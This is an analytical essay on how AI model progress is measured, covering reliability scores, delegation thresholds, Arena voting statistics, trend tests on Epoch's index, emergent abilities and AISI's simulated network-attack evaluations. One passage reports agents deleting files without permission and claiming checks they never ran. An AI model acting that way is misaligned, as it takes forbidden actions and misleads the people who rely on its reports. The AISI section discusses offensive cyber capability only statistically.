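The most thorough comparison over time is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped 24 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks because they contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and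 asked the models how confident they were in their results.

Accuracy rose substantially across these models, but the group's overall reliability score rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. *New Paper*, the group's summary of an earlier version, had reached the same conclusion from 18 months of releases, so the newer models did not change the findings much.

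But the score differs from what most users mean by reliability. Its consistency part is the average of (2q − 1)² over all tasks, where q is the share of runs that succeed on a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so a model that never succeeds counts as perfectly consistent. The researchers designed the measure this way to keep consistency separate from accuracy.

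In the group's online table, Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, one agent answers 34.7% of the questions correctly and another answers 71.5%, but both have a consistency score of 0.70. With five runs per task, that score means two runs of the same task disagree about 19% of the time. The chance that two runs both succeed is the accuracy minus half of that disagreement, or about 25% for the weaker agent and 62% for the stronger one. Much of the weaker agent's consistency comes from failing the same questions every time. These estimates are approximate, partly because the table may predate a correction the group made to its consistency calculation after an early preprint.

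So a flat consistency score is compatible with a large gain in repeat success. Replacing the weaker agent with the stronger one would more than double the number of questions on which two runs both succeed. But two runs would still disagree on nearly one question in five, which is no improvement on the weaker agent.

The group also measured other properties that affect how much checking an agent needs. Calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated confidence matches its success rate, has improved noticeably. But a model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't show which results to check. To be useful for that, confidence has to be higher on the tasks the model gets right than on those it gets wrong. Models have generally become better at making this distinction on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the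 most recent models are worse at it. If a model could reliably flag its own failures, the engineer in the repair example could skip most of the $20 checks.

The study covers only two tests with one scaffold each, and its customer-service results depend on just 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. A user who upgrades to a larger model may therefore get more successes but not more consistent results.

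### When review becomes the bottleneck

The same researchers point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their inconsistency because a person approves their work before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant, but may be unacceptable if nobody checks its work. Checking takes time, though, and a model that produces more work gives people more to check.

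A July 2026 study by He and colleagues of 802 software developers found that the number of pull requests was 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. If total review time stayed the same, each request would get less than half as much of it as before.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper end, developers did more than twice as much coding per release. Review is a likely reason, since someone has to approve, test and combine the extra code, but these totals don't rule out other explanations. Developers may have split the same work into smaller changes, or used AI to write experiments they never meant to release.

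A better model helps a team short of reviewers differently than it helps a team short of code. Suppose one engineer spends six hours a day checking repairs, at 15 minutes each, and sends back any that fail. Of the 24 repairs checked each day, about 17 pass with the cheaper model and about 20 with the more expensive one. If either model attempted twice as many repairs, the queue would grow, but the engineer would still approve the same number. To approve more, the engineer needs repairs that pass more often or take less time to check.

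## Why users notice little on quick questions and more when they hand over whole jobs

An engineer who checks 24 repairs a day would soon notice a model that fails half as often. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day has much less evidence. If this person asks 20 questions of a model that answers 99% correctly and 20 more of one that answers 99.5% correctly, there is a 74% chance that neither model gets anything wrong.

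Because of this ceiling effect, people base their preferences on things that differ, such as speed, length and tone. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a collection of reactions to OpenAI's December 2025 release, includes one from Matt Shumer, who had tested GPT-5.2 for two weeks. He considered its Pro version the best available for complex reasoning, but still preferred Claude Opus 4.5 for quick questions because it was fast and accurate and didn't waste his time. Another user found the leading models hard to tell apart "without a serious task", and thought much of the remaining difference was style.

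People can also mistake a pleasant tone for intelligence. Willison (2025) quotes a forecast by Thane Ruthenis, who suspected that one version of Claude Sonnet was popular mostly because of its personality. Ruthenis at first admired the summaries written by Deep Research, a research tool, but was less impressed after realizing how little substance most of them had.

### What blind votes can separate

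Blind comparisons hide a model's name, but its tone can still influence which answer people choose. The best-known ones take place on Arena (formerly LMArena), a website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks one or declares a tie. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 37% of requests in mid-2025 were hard and about 18% involved more than one turn of conversation. Most votes therefore follow a single exchange about something fairly ordinary.

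Suppose voters compare an older model that is 99% accurate with a newer one that is 99.5% accurate. If they always choose the correct answer when only one is correct, and otherwise choose at random, the newer model would win 50.25% of votes. Detecting so small an edge would take about 420,000 votes, by a rule of thumb in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026). And if voters liked the older model's style enough to choose it 51% of the time when both answers were right or both were wrong, it would win overall.

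Most pairs of models on Arena are much easier to separate than this. Lee found that in the median pair with at least 200 votes, excluding ties, voters preferred one model about 82% of the time. Many of those pairs were mismatches, though, because clear differences tend to attract more votes. In 17.6% of the pairs, the preferred model won no more than 60% of votes. When a pair is that close, an inconclusive result is often due to too few votes, so it is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

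In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Not every tie reflects a ceiling effect, since two answers can also be equally bad.

Voters often saw no difference between two versions of a model, but when they did choose one, they agreed with each other more than the models' overall scores predicted. For example, those scores gave an early version of the model Yi-Large a 55% chance of beating the later one, but it won 65% of their 229 direct contests that weren't ties. Voters may be agreeing about style, since Bakshi and colleagues found that similarity in wording and formatting predicted this effect better than similarity in meaning did. The 2025 votes suggest the same, but there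 are far fewer of them.

A few votes can decide which of two nearly equal models ranks higher. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, replaced one version of GPT-4 with its successor at the top of Arena's ranking. In both votes, the successor had lost to a much weaker model. One vote was on a request about making Python packages, and the other was on a request for programming project ideas for a student's CV.

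Harder requests separate strong models better. In November 2025 LMArena began ranking models separately on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives this comparison from 1 December:

| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Expected share of votes for Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 65% |

The last row converts the difference in scores into a share of votes, as with chess ratings. Two models that were nearly tied among general users were far apart among experts. The two columns differ in both who votes and how hard the prompts are, so experts' tastes may explain part of the change. LMArena chose this pair because the contrast was large.

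A newer release doesn't always do relatively better with experts. Grok 4 scored 22 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while its successor, Grok 4.1, scored 25 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones. A person can also judge the answer to an expert's question by reading it, whereas a job of several hours may contain errors that are only found when somebody uses the result. Arena launched a separate ranking for agents in June 2026.

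### When handing over a job starts to pay

Delegating a job is a yes-or-no decision, so a gradual improvement in a model can change people's behaviour suddenly. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, while delegating it to a model takes 5 minutes to write the instructions and 10 to check the result. If the person catches every failure and redoes those jobs by hand, delegating takes an average of 15 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes per job, where p is the model's success rate. Delegating therefore saves time whenever p is above 25%.

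Now suppose half of the failures go unnoticed at first, and each of those takes 240 minutes to fix. The average failure then takes 150 minutes to fix, halfway between 60 and 240, and delegating saves time only when p is above 70%.

In general, delegating pays if

p > 1 − (h − s − v) / f

where h is the time the job takes by hand, s the time to specify it, v the time to check it, and f the average time a failure costs. The threshold rises when failures become more expensive, and also when jobs become harder to specify or check.

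| Success rate | Average time if every failure is caught | Average time if half of failures slip through |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 min | 128 min |
| 50% | 45 min | 90 min |
| 70% | 33 min | 60 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 30 min |

If an older model completes each step correctly 99% of the time and a newer one 99.5%, their success rates on a 69-step job are 50% and 71%. Suppose the job takes 60 minutes by hand. For a person who misses half of the failures, it takes an average of 90 minutes with the older model and 59 with the newer one. This person was right to avoid the older model, but the newer one is worth using because it is slightly faster than working by hand.

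However, someone who did every job by hand and now delegates them all saves only about a minute per job. Someone who catches every failure was already delegating to the older model, and saves about 12 minutes per job by switching to the newer one, without changing how they work. People who report that a release changed how they work may therefore have gained less from it than people who report no change.

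If the next release halves the error rate again, success on the 69-step job rises to 84%, and the average time for the person who misses half of the failures falls to about 39 minutes. That saves another 20 minutes, even though nobody crosses a new threshold for delegating. A later release may therefore save someone more time than the one that led them to start delegating.

Handing over a job can also become worthwhile without a new model. If better tests let the same person catch nine failures in ten instead of half, a failure wastes 78 minutes on average and the threshold success rate drops from 70% to 42%, so the older model, which succeeds 50% of the time, is worth using.

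Failures can be hard to catch because agents don't always report them honestly. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in October 2026 and found that even leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran. When no one checks the work, an agent may need to be very reliable. A March 2025 post on Willison's blog called this the "capability-reliability gap" and gave the example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time.

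Real users don't know their thresholds this precisely, and they have to estimate a model's success rate from a few attempts. Someone who gave up on delegating last year won't learn that the success rate has risen until they try again.

### Willison's changing view of Claude Opus 4.5

On the day Claude Opus 4.5 was released, Simon Willison wrote that he had spent a weekend using a preview of it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, to prepare a new version of his database tool sqlite-utils. The model did most of the work on 20 sets of changes across 39 files, adding about 2,000 lines and deleting about 1,200.

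Willison's preview of Claude Opus 4.5 expired with a few tasks left to do, so he went back to the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that he "kept on working at the same pace". In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), he called Opus 4.5 clearly excellent but couldn't say with confidence that his work had revealed a meaningful difference between the two models. He concluded that everyday programming was a worse test of a new model than he had expected.

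He mostly blamed himself. He used to keep a collection of tasks just beyond what the best models could do, but newer models had solved them one by one and he hadn't found replacements. He also wanted AI labs to publish prompts that failed on the previous model and succeeded on the new one, which would interest him more than a gain of a few points on a benchmark.

Willison soon changed his mind. On 4 January 2026 he wrote that November's models felt like an inflection point, where incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems become solvable. His line is close to the delegation threshold, except that it depends only on the model, while the threshold calculated above also depends on how well the user can specify and check the work.

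By November 2026, Willison considered Opus 4.5 "a consequential model". In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he recalls that it was the first model he had used in Claude Code whose default result was generally right. Before then, he hadn't used Claude Code every day because he had to correct it so often that it wasn't clearly faster than working alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold.

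The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely. If earlier models needed so much correction, going back to Sonnet 4.5 should have slowed him down. The remaining tasks that Sunday may have been short or easy enough for either model. Or he may have been supervising so closely that he caught mistakes before they spread, and his own attention limited how fast the work went. Either would hide an advantage that appeared later, when he let the model work for longer on harder problems. His memory of Sonnet 4.5 may also have become less favourable as he got used to better models.

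The anniversary post names two more inflection points in the same year. The second came in June and July with Claude Fable 5, which he found could solve problems by persisting if he gave it a goal and the tools it needed. The third came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and game development. He told Claude Opus 5.5 that a strategy game wasn't fun enough, and it spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game. He found the results deeply entertaining.

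He couldn't decide whether Claude Fable 5.2 was a fourth inflection point or "just another incremental improvement". Over the previous three weeks he had published three new versions of Datasette, his data publishing software, and five of his command-line tool LLM. He was getting a great deal done, but he couldn't tell from that how much was due to the latest release. A user might report three or four inflection points in twelve months even if progress were steady, provided that different kinds of work have different thresholds and the models pass them one after another.

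### What else could explain the winter of 2025

Other programmers noticed a change at about the same time. Karpathy made the strongest statement, writing in February 2026 that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he acknowledged "a number of asterisks" (quoted by Willison). He attributed the change to higher quality, better coherence over long periods and greater tenacity. Someone asking quick questions would have little chance to notice the last two.

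Better scaffolds are one alternative explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025, to keep working after summarising its earlier work and clearing its context window. OpenAI said this allowed the model to finish jobs that had previously failed for lack of context space. Willison pointed out that Claude Code already summarised long sessions automatically, so it was unclear how much was new. The training and the scaffold were designed to work together, so a user couldn't easily separate their effects.

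A later comparison suggests that scaffolds affect cost more consistently than success rates. In September 2026 Arena tested 21 combinations of models and coding scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. But Arena compared scaffolds available at the same time, so its test doesn't measure how much scaffolds improved between summer 2025 and January 2026. Willison's switch on that Sunday evening is closer to a controlled test, because he stayed in Claude Code and changed only the model. He noticed no difference, though the test lasted only a few hours.

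Price may also have played a part. Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a third of what Anthropic had charged for the previous Opus. Some people who said the model had improved may have been comparing it with the cheaper Sonnet they had used before.

Willison says that he and many others spent December experimenting with the new tools and were ready to use them for real work by January. Someone who has stopped delegating needs free time to discover that it has become worthwhile, so the holidays could have led people to notice several months of improvement within a few weeks. But the holidays alone don't explain why people kept using the tools once they were back at work. Either the tools had become useful enough to keep, or people had learned to use them better.

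Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, made few contributions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in most months from June to November 2025, and many more in December, January and February. In March he used an agent to make Shopify's template software Liquid 53% faster through about 120 automated experiments. He used a variant of a new method from Karpathy, in which an agent proposes and tests many small improvements. Liquid had 974 tests, so the agent could easily check each attempt. The GitHub record is better evidence than a recollection, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the model, the tests or the method.

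Many early converts also chose work that didn't require a very reliable model. The writer Paul Ford used Claude Code to finish side projects he had put off for a decade or more. Chris Ashworth, who runs a theatre software company, built a lighting design application for three people. A missed error in a private project usually does far less harm than one in a company's billing system, so these users could benefit from a model that a cautious company would still have rejected.

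Ashworth had tried AI coding tools occasionally over two years and dismissed them each time, until January 2026. His change of mind is more convincing because he wasn't inclined to like the tools. But anyone who checks only occasionally will experience the progress of several releases as a single jump.

Selective memory is harder to rule out. In a January post about November's inflection point, Willison named GPT-5.2, which OpenAI didn't release until December. In his anniversary post, he credited the GPT-5.1 models instead. The difference is small, but it shows how quickly people can lose track of which release they remember. The posts he collected under the label "november-2025-inflection" are also a poor sample of programmers, because people who noticed nothing had little reason to write.

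Testimony is good evidence that a model completed a particular job, especially when others can inspect the result. The computer scientist Donald Knuth reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Mathematicians can check the solution for themselves. His report doesn't show how often the model would solve similarly hard problems, or whether Opus 4.5 would have solved this one.

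A user's own comparison is less reliable because it usually covers only a few jobs. Suppose one model succeeds on 50% of jobs and another on 71%, and many people give ten jobs to each. About 11% of these people would see the weaker model do better, and another 11% would see a tie. Even careful users would therefore disagree about a release that made a large difference. Agreement among many users is stronger evidence, provided they formed their opinions independently and before one view became popular.

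### Mixed reactions to GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025. On launch day, Krietzberg described it in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* as more of an incremental update than a breakthrough. John Licato, an AI researcher at the University of South Florida, told him it was disappointing only relative to what people expected from "the big version number", and that GPT-4.2 would have been a better name. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, thought improvements across the field were slowing.

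OpenAI also made GPT-5 hard to judge. ChatGPT was supposed to send easy questions to a fast model and difficult ones to a model that reasoned for longer, but the switching failed for part of the first day. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thezvi considered the fast model little better than GPT-4o, apart from changes to its personality, but thought the reasoning model was a substantial upgrade over o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

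Most users therefore saw the smaller improvement, because they weren't using the reasoning model, which had improved most. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7% after the release. Among Plus subscribers, it rose from 7% to 24%.

The same post points out that GPT-5 fit METR's trend for longer tasks. Krietzberg's description was accurate in that GPT-5 was an incremental gain. But the trend was steep, so an incremental gain could still make a considerable difference to people with long jobs.

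*GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* describes the reaction to GPT-5.2 as muted, partly because people had grown tired of new models. Many found its personality cold or argumentative, and one person who approved of its work still called the personality "horrific". But feedback on long and complex coding jobs was strongly positive.

Two users described jobs of several hours. One had GPT-5.2 spend 12 hours upgrading a large program, and had to tell it to continue only a couple of times. Another, Aldo Cortesi, gave three coding agents the same detailed specification for reorganising a program and went for a three-hour walk. When he came back, Google's agent had got stuck in a loop and Anthropic's hadn't followed the specification. OpenAI's had written 4,500 lines across 40 files, and he judged the result "pretty good". His test is more informative than most because all three agents had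 the same job, although a second run might have ended differently.

Some users with difficult work were dissatisfied. Abram Demski, who does mathematical research on AI, found that GPT-5.2 confidently gave him nonsense on a hard problem, while Opus 4.5 did best. Another user waited nearly an hour for the Pro version to prepare presentation slides and got an error message. Long jobs make a model's strengths easier to see, but a failure also wastes more of the user's time.

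GPT-5.2 had a muted reception, though its gain on Epoch's index was the largest between successive OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 barely gained on the same index, yet Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found it a meaningful step in practice. Both gains are small compared with the index's uncertainty, so neither reaction contradicts the index.

Lambert said he had repeatedly abandoned OpenAI's earlier agents because of small failures. GPT-5.2 Codex, for example, would fail at an operation in git, the system programmers use to track changes, and he or Claude would have to repair the damage. He said such failures had stopped with GPT-5.4. This improvement might barely change the score on a benchmark that tests the difficult parts of a job, but one failed routine operation can force a person to step in, which ends the benefit of delegating.

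He judged agents on ease of use, speed and cost as well as correctness, and gave some of the credit to OpenAI's app, fast mode and generous usage limits. He also found that both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tended to forget items when he gave them several tasks in one message. He still typed "claude" at the start of his day because he enjoyed using it a bit more, so tone can influence the choice of model even for someone who delegates whole jobs.

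### The complaint that progress was "mostly bullshit"

The best-known complaint about recent models came from Dean Valentine, who used them for long, difficult work. He had co-founded ZeroPath, a company that uses AI to find security flaws in large programs. In spring 2025 he published *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, took the complaint seriously because Valentine was generally optimistic about AI.

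Valentine reported that switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 immediately improved his company's results. Two later versions of Sonnet brought smaller gains, and none of the other new models, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference. Most of the founders he had spoken to at other AI companies had also seen impressive benchmark results followed by mediocre performance in their products.

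He considered three explanations. Labs might be cheating by training on the test answers, benchmarks might no longer track usefulness, or the models might be able to do exactly what he wanted but not inclined to. His customers needed to hear only about flaws that attackers could exploit, but models kept reporting harmless code as potentially dangerous. He suspected that training had taught them to sound smart in conversation.

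In the replies, an OpenAI employee who worked on evaluations thought Valentine had mistaken narrow progress for no progress, since models had improved greatly at mathematics and well-defined coding problems. A Google DeepMind employee denied that the company cheated intentionally, but agreed that benchmarks had mostly stopped predicting usefulness. Others wondered whether Valentine's scaffold suited older models better, or whether his internal tests had become too easy to show further gains.

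One commenter suggested almost the opposite of a ceiling effect. A professional would probably need much longer than an hour to find an important flaw in an unfamiliar program, and METR's results implied that models of the time would usually fail at tasks that long. If so, a new model could be considerably better and still fail nearly every time.

This could explain why Valentine and the people who asked quick questions were unimpressed by the same releases. The quick questions were too easy to show a difference between the models, and his security work may have been too hard.

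After the release of Opus 4.5, someone returned to the discussion to ask whether Valentine's experience had changed. Someone who appears to be Valentine replied that it was "completely different" and that the latest Codex models were finding remarkable security flaws. This is some of the more persuasive testimony that long jobs had become feasible, because it came from a critic who had been following the same kind of work since 2024. But the reply included no figures, and Valentine had credited much of his product's earlier improvement to ordinary engineering in his original post, and that engineering presumably continued.

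## How to tell a jump from steady progress

Valentine's later reply doesn't show whether the newest models had improved faster than usual. Checking that requires fitting a trend to earlier releases and comparing the new model's result with the trend's prediction for its release date. The comparison needs a stated unit, because the same results can look like a jump in one unit and steady progress in another. It also needs a range of uncertainty, because results always scatter around a trend, and a release is a step change only if its result falls clearly outside the usual scatter.

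### Counting a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of jumps in the history of technology, measures a jump by how many years early it came compared with the earlier trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine arrived 95 years early. A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and a longer one counts as large. A jump counts as robust only if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to fall clearly outside any plausible continuation.

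Researchers examined 38 trends, most of which they chose because a jump seemed likely, and found 88 jumps that put progress at least ten years ahead of the previous trend. Only 14 of these were both large and robust. Whether they found a jump often depended on what they measured. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but the researchers found no clear progress in energy per dollar.

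The number of jumps also depended on the assumed growth curve. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made 11 jumps of more than ten years' progress between 1637 and 1876 if the researchers assumed linear or exponential growth, and none if they assumed hyperbolic growth.

Neither of the study's two AI cases contained a ten-year jump. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition competition in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to switch to deep learning. But the competition had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with.

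A ten-year threshold is too coarse for language models, and months are a more useful unit. A ten-year jump would be about 140 points on Epoch AI's index, but the weakest model on its September 2026 list, a small one from April 2023, is only about 113 points below GPT-6 Astra.

### Applying the test to Epoch's index

Epoch AI publishes nearly everything the test requires. It fits a straight line to the scores of the reasoning models that took the lead on its index, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. The line rises 14 points a year. Epoch also calculates a range around the line that should contain the next leader's score 90% of the time, allowing for errors in the scores and for how far past leaders' scores were from the line.

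The table applies this to six releases. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from Epoch's separate September 2026 post on that model, and scores differ slightly between editions of the index.

| Release | Date | Score | Trend for that date | 90% range | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | 147.4–153.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | 151.4–157.9 | −0.9 |
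| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | 152.3–158.9 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2–164.8 | +1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 | +0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | +1.4 |

None of the six is a step change on this index. GPT-5, which disappointed many people, scored almost exactly on the trend line. From GPT-5.5 Pro to Astra, the best score rose by about five points in a little over four months, or roughly 14 points a year.

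Astra provides the strictest test. Epoch took its data on 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to release Astra, so the line was a prediction for that model. The other five models helped determine the line, so a good fit is less impressive for them.

The test would miss many gains that users care about. Astra would have needed to score 5.5 points above the trend to fall outside the 90% range, which is nearly five months of progress at 14 or 15 points a year. Leaders on this index have typically stayed at the top for about seven weeks, during which the trend rises about two points. A release that brought three months of progress at once would still fall inside the range.

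Users also see progress through the models of the company they use, and that progress can be less steady than progress at the frontier. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that changed Willison's mind, scored about four points below the frontier trend for its date. But it scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.1, released less than four months earlier, a rate of about 18 points a year. Someone who used only Claude would have seen faster progress than the frontier trend.

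### A single jump or a steeper trend

A release that is far above the trend may be a single jump, after which progress returns to its old rate, or the first point on a steeper line. Only later releases can show which it is.

OpenAI's o1 is the clearest jump on Epoch AI's index. Models without built-in reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year, a trend that implies a top score of about 134 on 17 December 2024, with a 90% range of 129 to 139. o1 scored 142.7, which put it about 16 months ahead of the trend. o1-mini, the first reasoning model on the index, had come out three months earlier and scored 136.6, still within the range for its date. The comparison benefits slightly from hindsight, because Epoch AI fitted the trend to models released as late as February 2025.

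Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress by fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three of the measures, Epoch's index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. In this fit, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well.

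The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and can't use outside tools, conditions that labs haven't focused on in training. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the researchers could have missed a change. They also warn that the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

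### All-or-nothing scoring and "emergent abilities"

A scoring rule can produce a jump even when the model improves steadily. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 60%. The average number of correct digits rises from 5 to 9.5, but a reader who saw only the share of fully correct answers would think the model had suddenly learned arithmetic.

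This was the core of a dispute that began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens of examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, where models performed at about chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. These jumps with scale are easy to confuse with jumps over time because developers kept releasing larger models.

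Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave credit only for picking the right option from a list. When the researchers scored the same arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, the improvement became smooth. Their explanation uses the same formula as compounding over steps, with the length of the answer in place of the number of steps.

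Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could make gradual gains look like emergence. In a 2023 blog post, Wei answered the criticism by arguing that the strict score is often the one people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their error in predicting text instead of by their size. They found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until this error fell below a threshold. The threshold remained when they used scores that give partial credit.

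The scoring rule explains many of the early examples, but perhaps not all of them. Someone comparing two releases can check for this effect by also looking at a score that gives partial credit. If the partial-credit score rose steadily while the strict score jumped, the model probably didn't acquire a new ability.

### A 32-step attack that one model could finish

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published both kinds of score for a test called "The Last Ones". A model has to attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for two Anthropic models, each with ten attempts and up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

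| | Average steps completed | Attacks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |

Compounding can explain most of this. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting past every step and its attempt ends at the first failure. To average 16 steps, it must succeed at about 95.3% of the steps it tries, and to average 22, about 97.6%. That improvement requires roughly halving the error rate per step, from 4.7% to 2.4%, but it doesn't require any single step to suddenly become possible.

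The same calculation predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish 22% of its attacks and Mythos Preview 46%. Both finished fewer, although ten attempts are too few to rule out chance. A likely reason is that some steps stop models much more often than others. On AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", Mythos Preview got stuck in one section and never finished.

The number of finished attacks is also weak evidence that the models differ at all. If the models were equally likely to finish and three of the 20 attempts succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The average number of steps uses information from every attempt, so it better measures how much the model improved.

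Completion can still be the score that matters. A model that reliably stops at step 16 of 32 helps only an attacker who can carry out the other 16 steps. Once a model can finish, someone without that skill can run it several times and needs only one success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one complete attack in five attempts is 83%.

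Short tests showed much less sign of a jump. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview scored over 85% on isolated "apprentice" challenges, about the same as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The difference appeared when the model had to link many actions.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Two versions under the same name can therefore differ about as much as two releases. The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so none of these results shows how well the models would do against a protected company.

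### From 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar game-like environments, rose in large jumps, unlike Epoch's straight line. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

These results come from ARC Prize's standard harness, which it uses for like-for-like comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, which Astra achieved on the same day in a provider-specific harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Putting that score in the same series as Opus 4.6's 0.5% would count the harness's contribution as progress between models.

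Whether Astra's result was ahead of the earlier trend depends on the unit. The best score rose by about 30 percentage points in the four months to July, or 7.4 a month. At that rate it would have reached about 40% by 3 September, which puts Astra three months ahead of the trend. But a percentage has to rise slowly near zero and again near 100, so a straight line is a poor choice of trend.

Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, avoid this problem. They rose from 1:199 to about 3:7 over those four months, roughly tripling every month. At that pace, the score would have reached about 66% on 3 September, slightly above Astra's, so Astra was on trend when measured in odds. But two earlier points are a very poor basis for a trend, and AI Impacts would not call a departure from it robust in either unit.

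The same reasoning explains how a model can be on trend on Epoch's index and still make an enormous gain on one test. An index score is a position on a scale of general ability. In the usual statistical model, which Epoch AI used for its mathematics score, the chance of solving a problem depends on how far a model's ability is above or below the problem's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

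Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the problem, and a sets how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between them. While ability is far below the difficulty, the chance stays near zero. It rises fastest as ability passes the difficulty, then levels off near 100%. A steady climb in ability therefore looks like a sudden rise on any one test whose problems are about equally hard. An index made of many tests smooths these rises, because their scores jump at different times.

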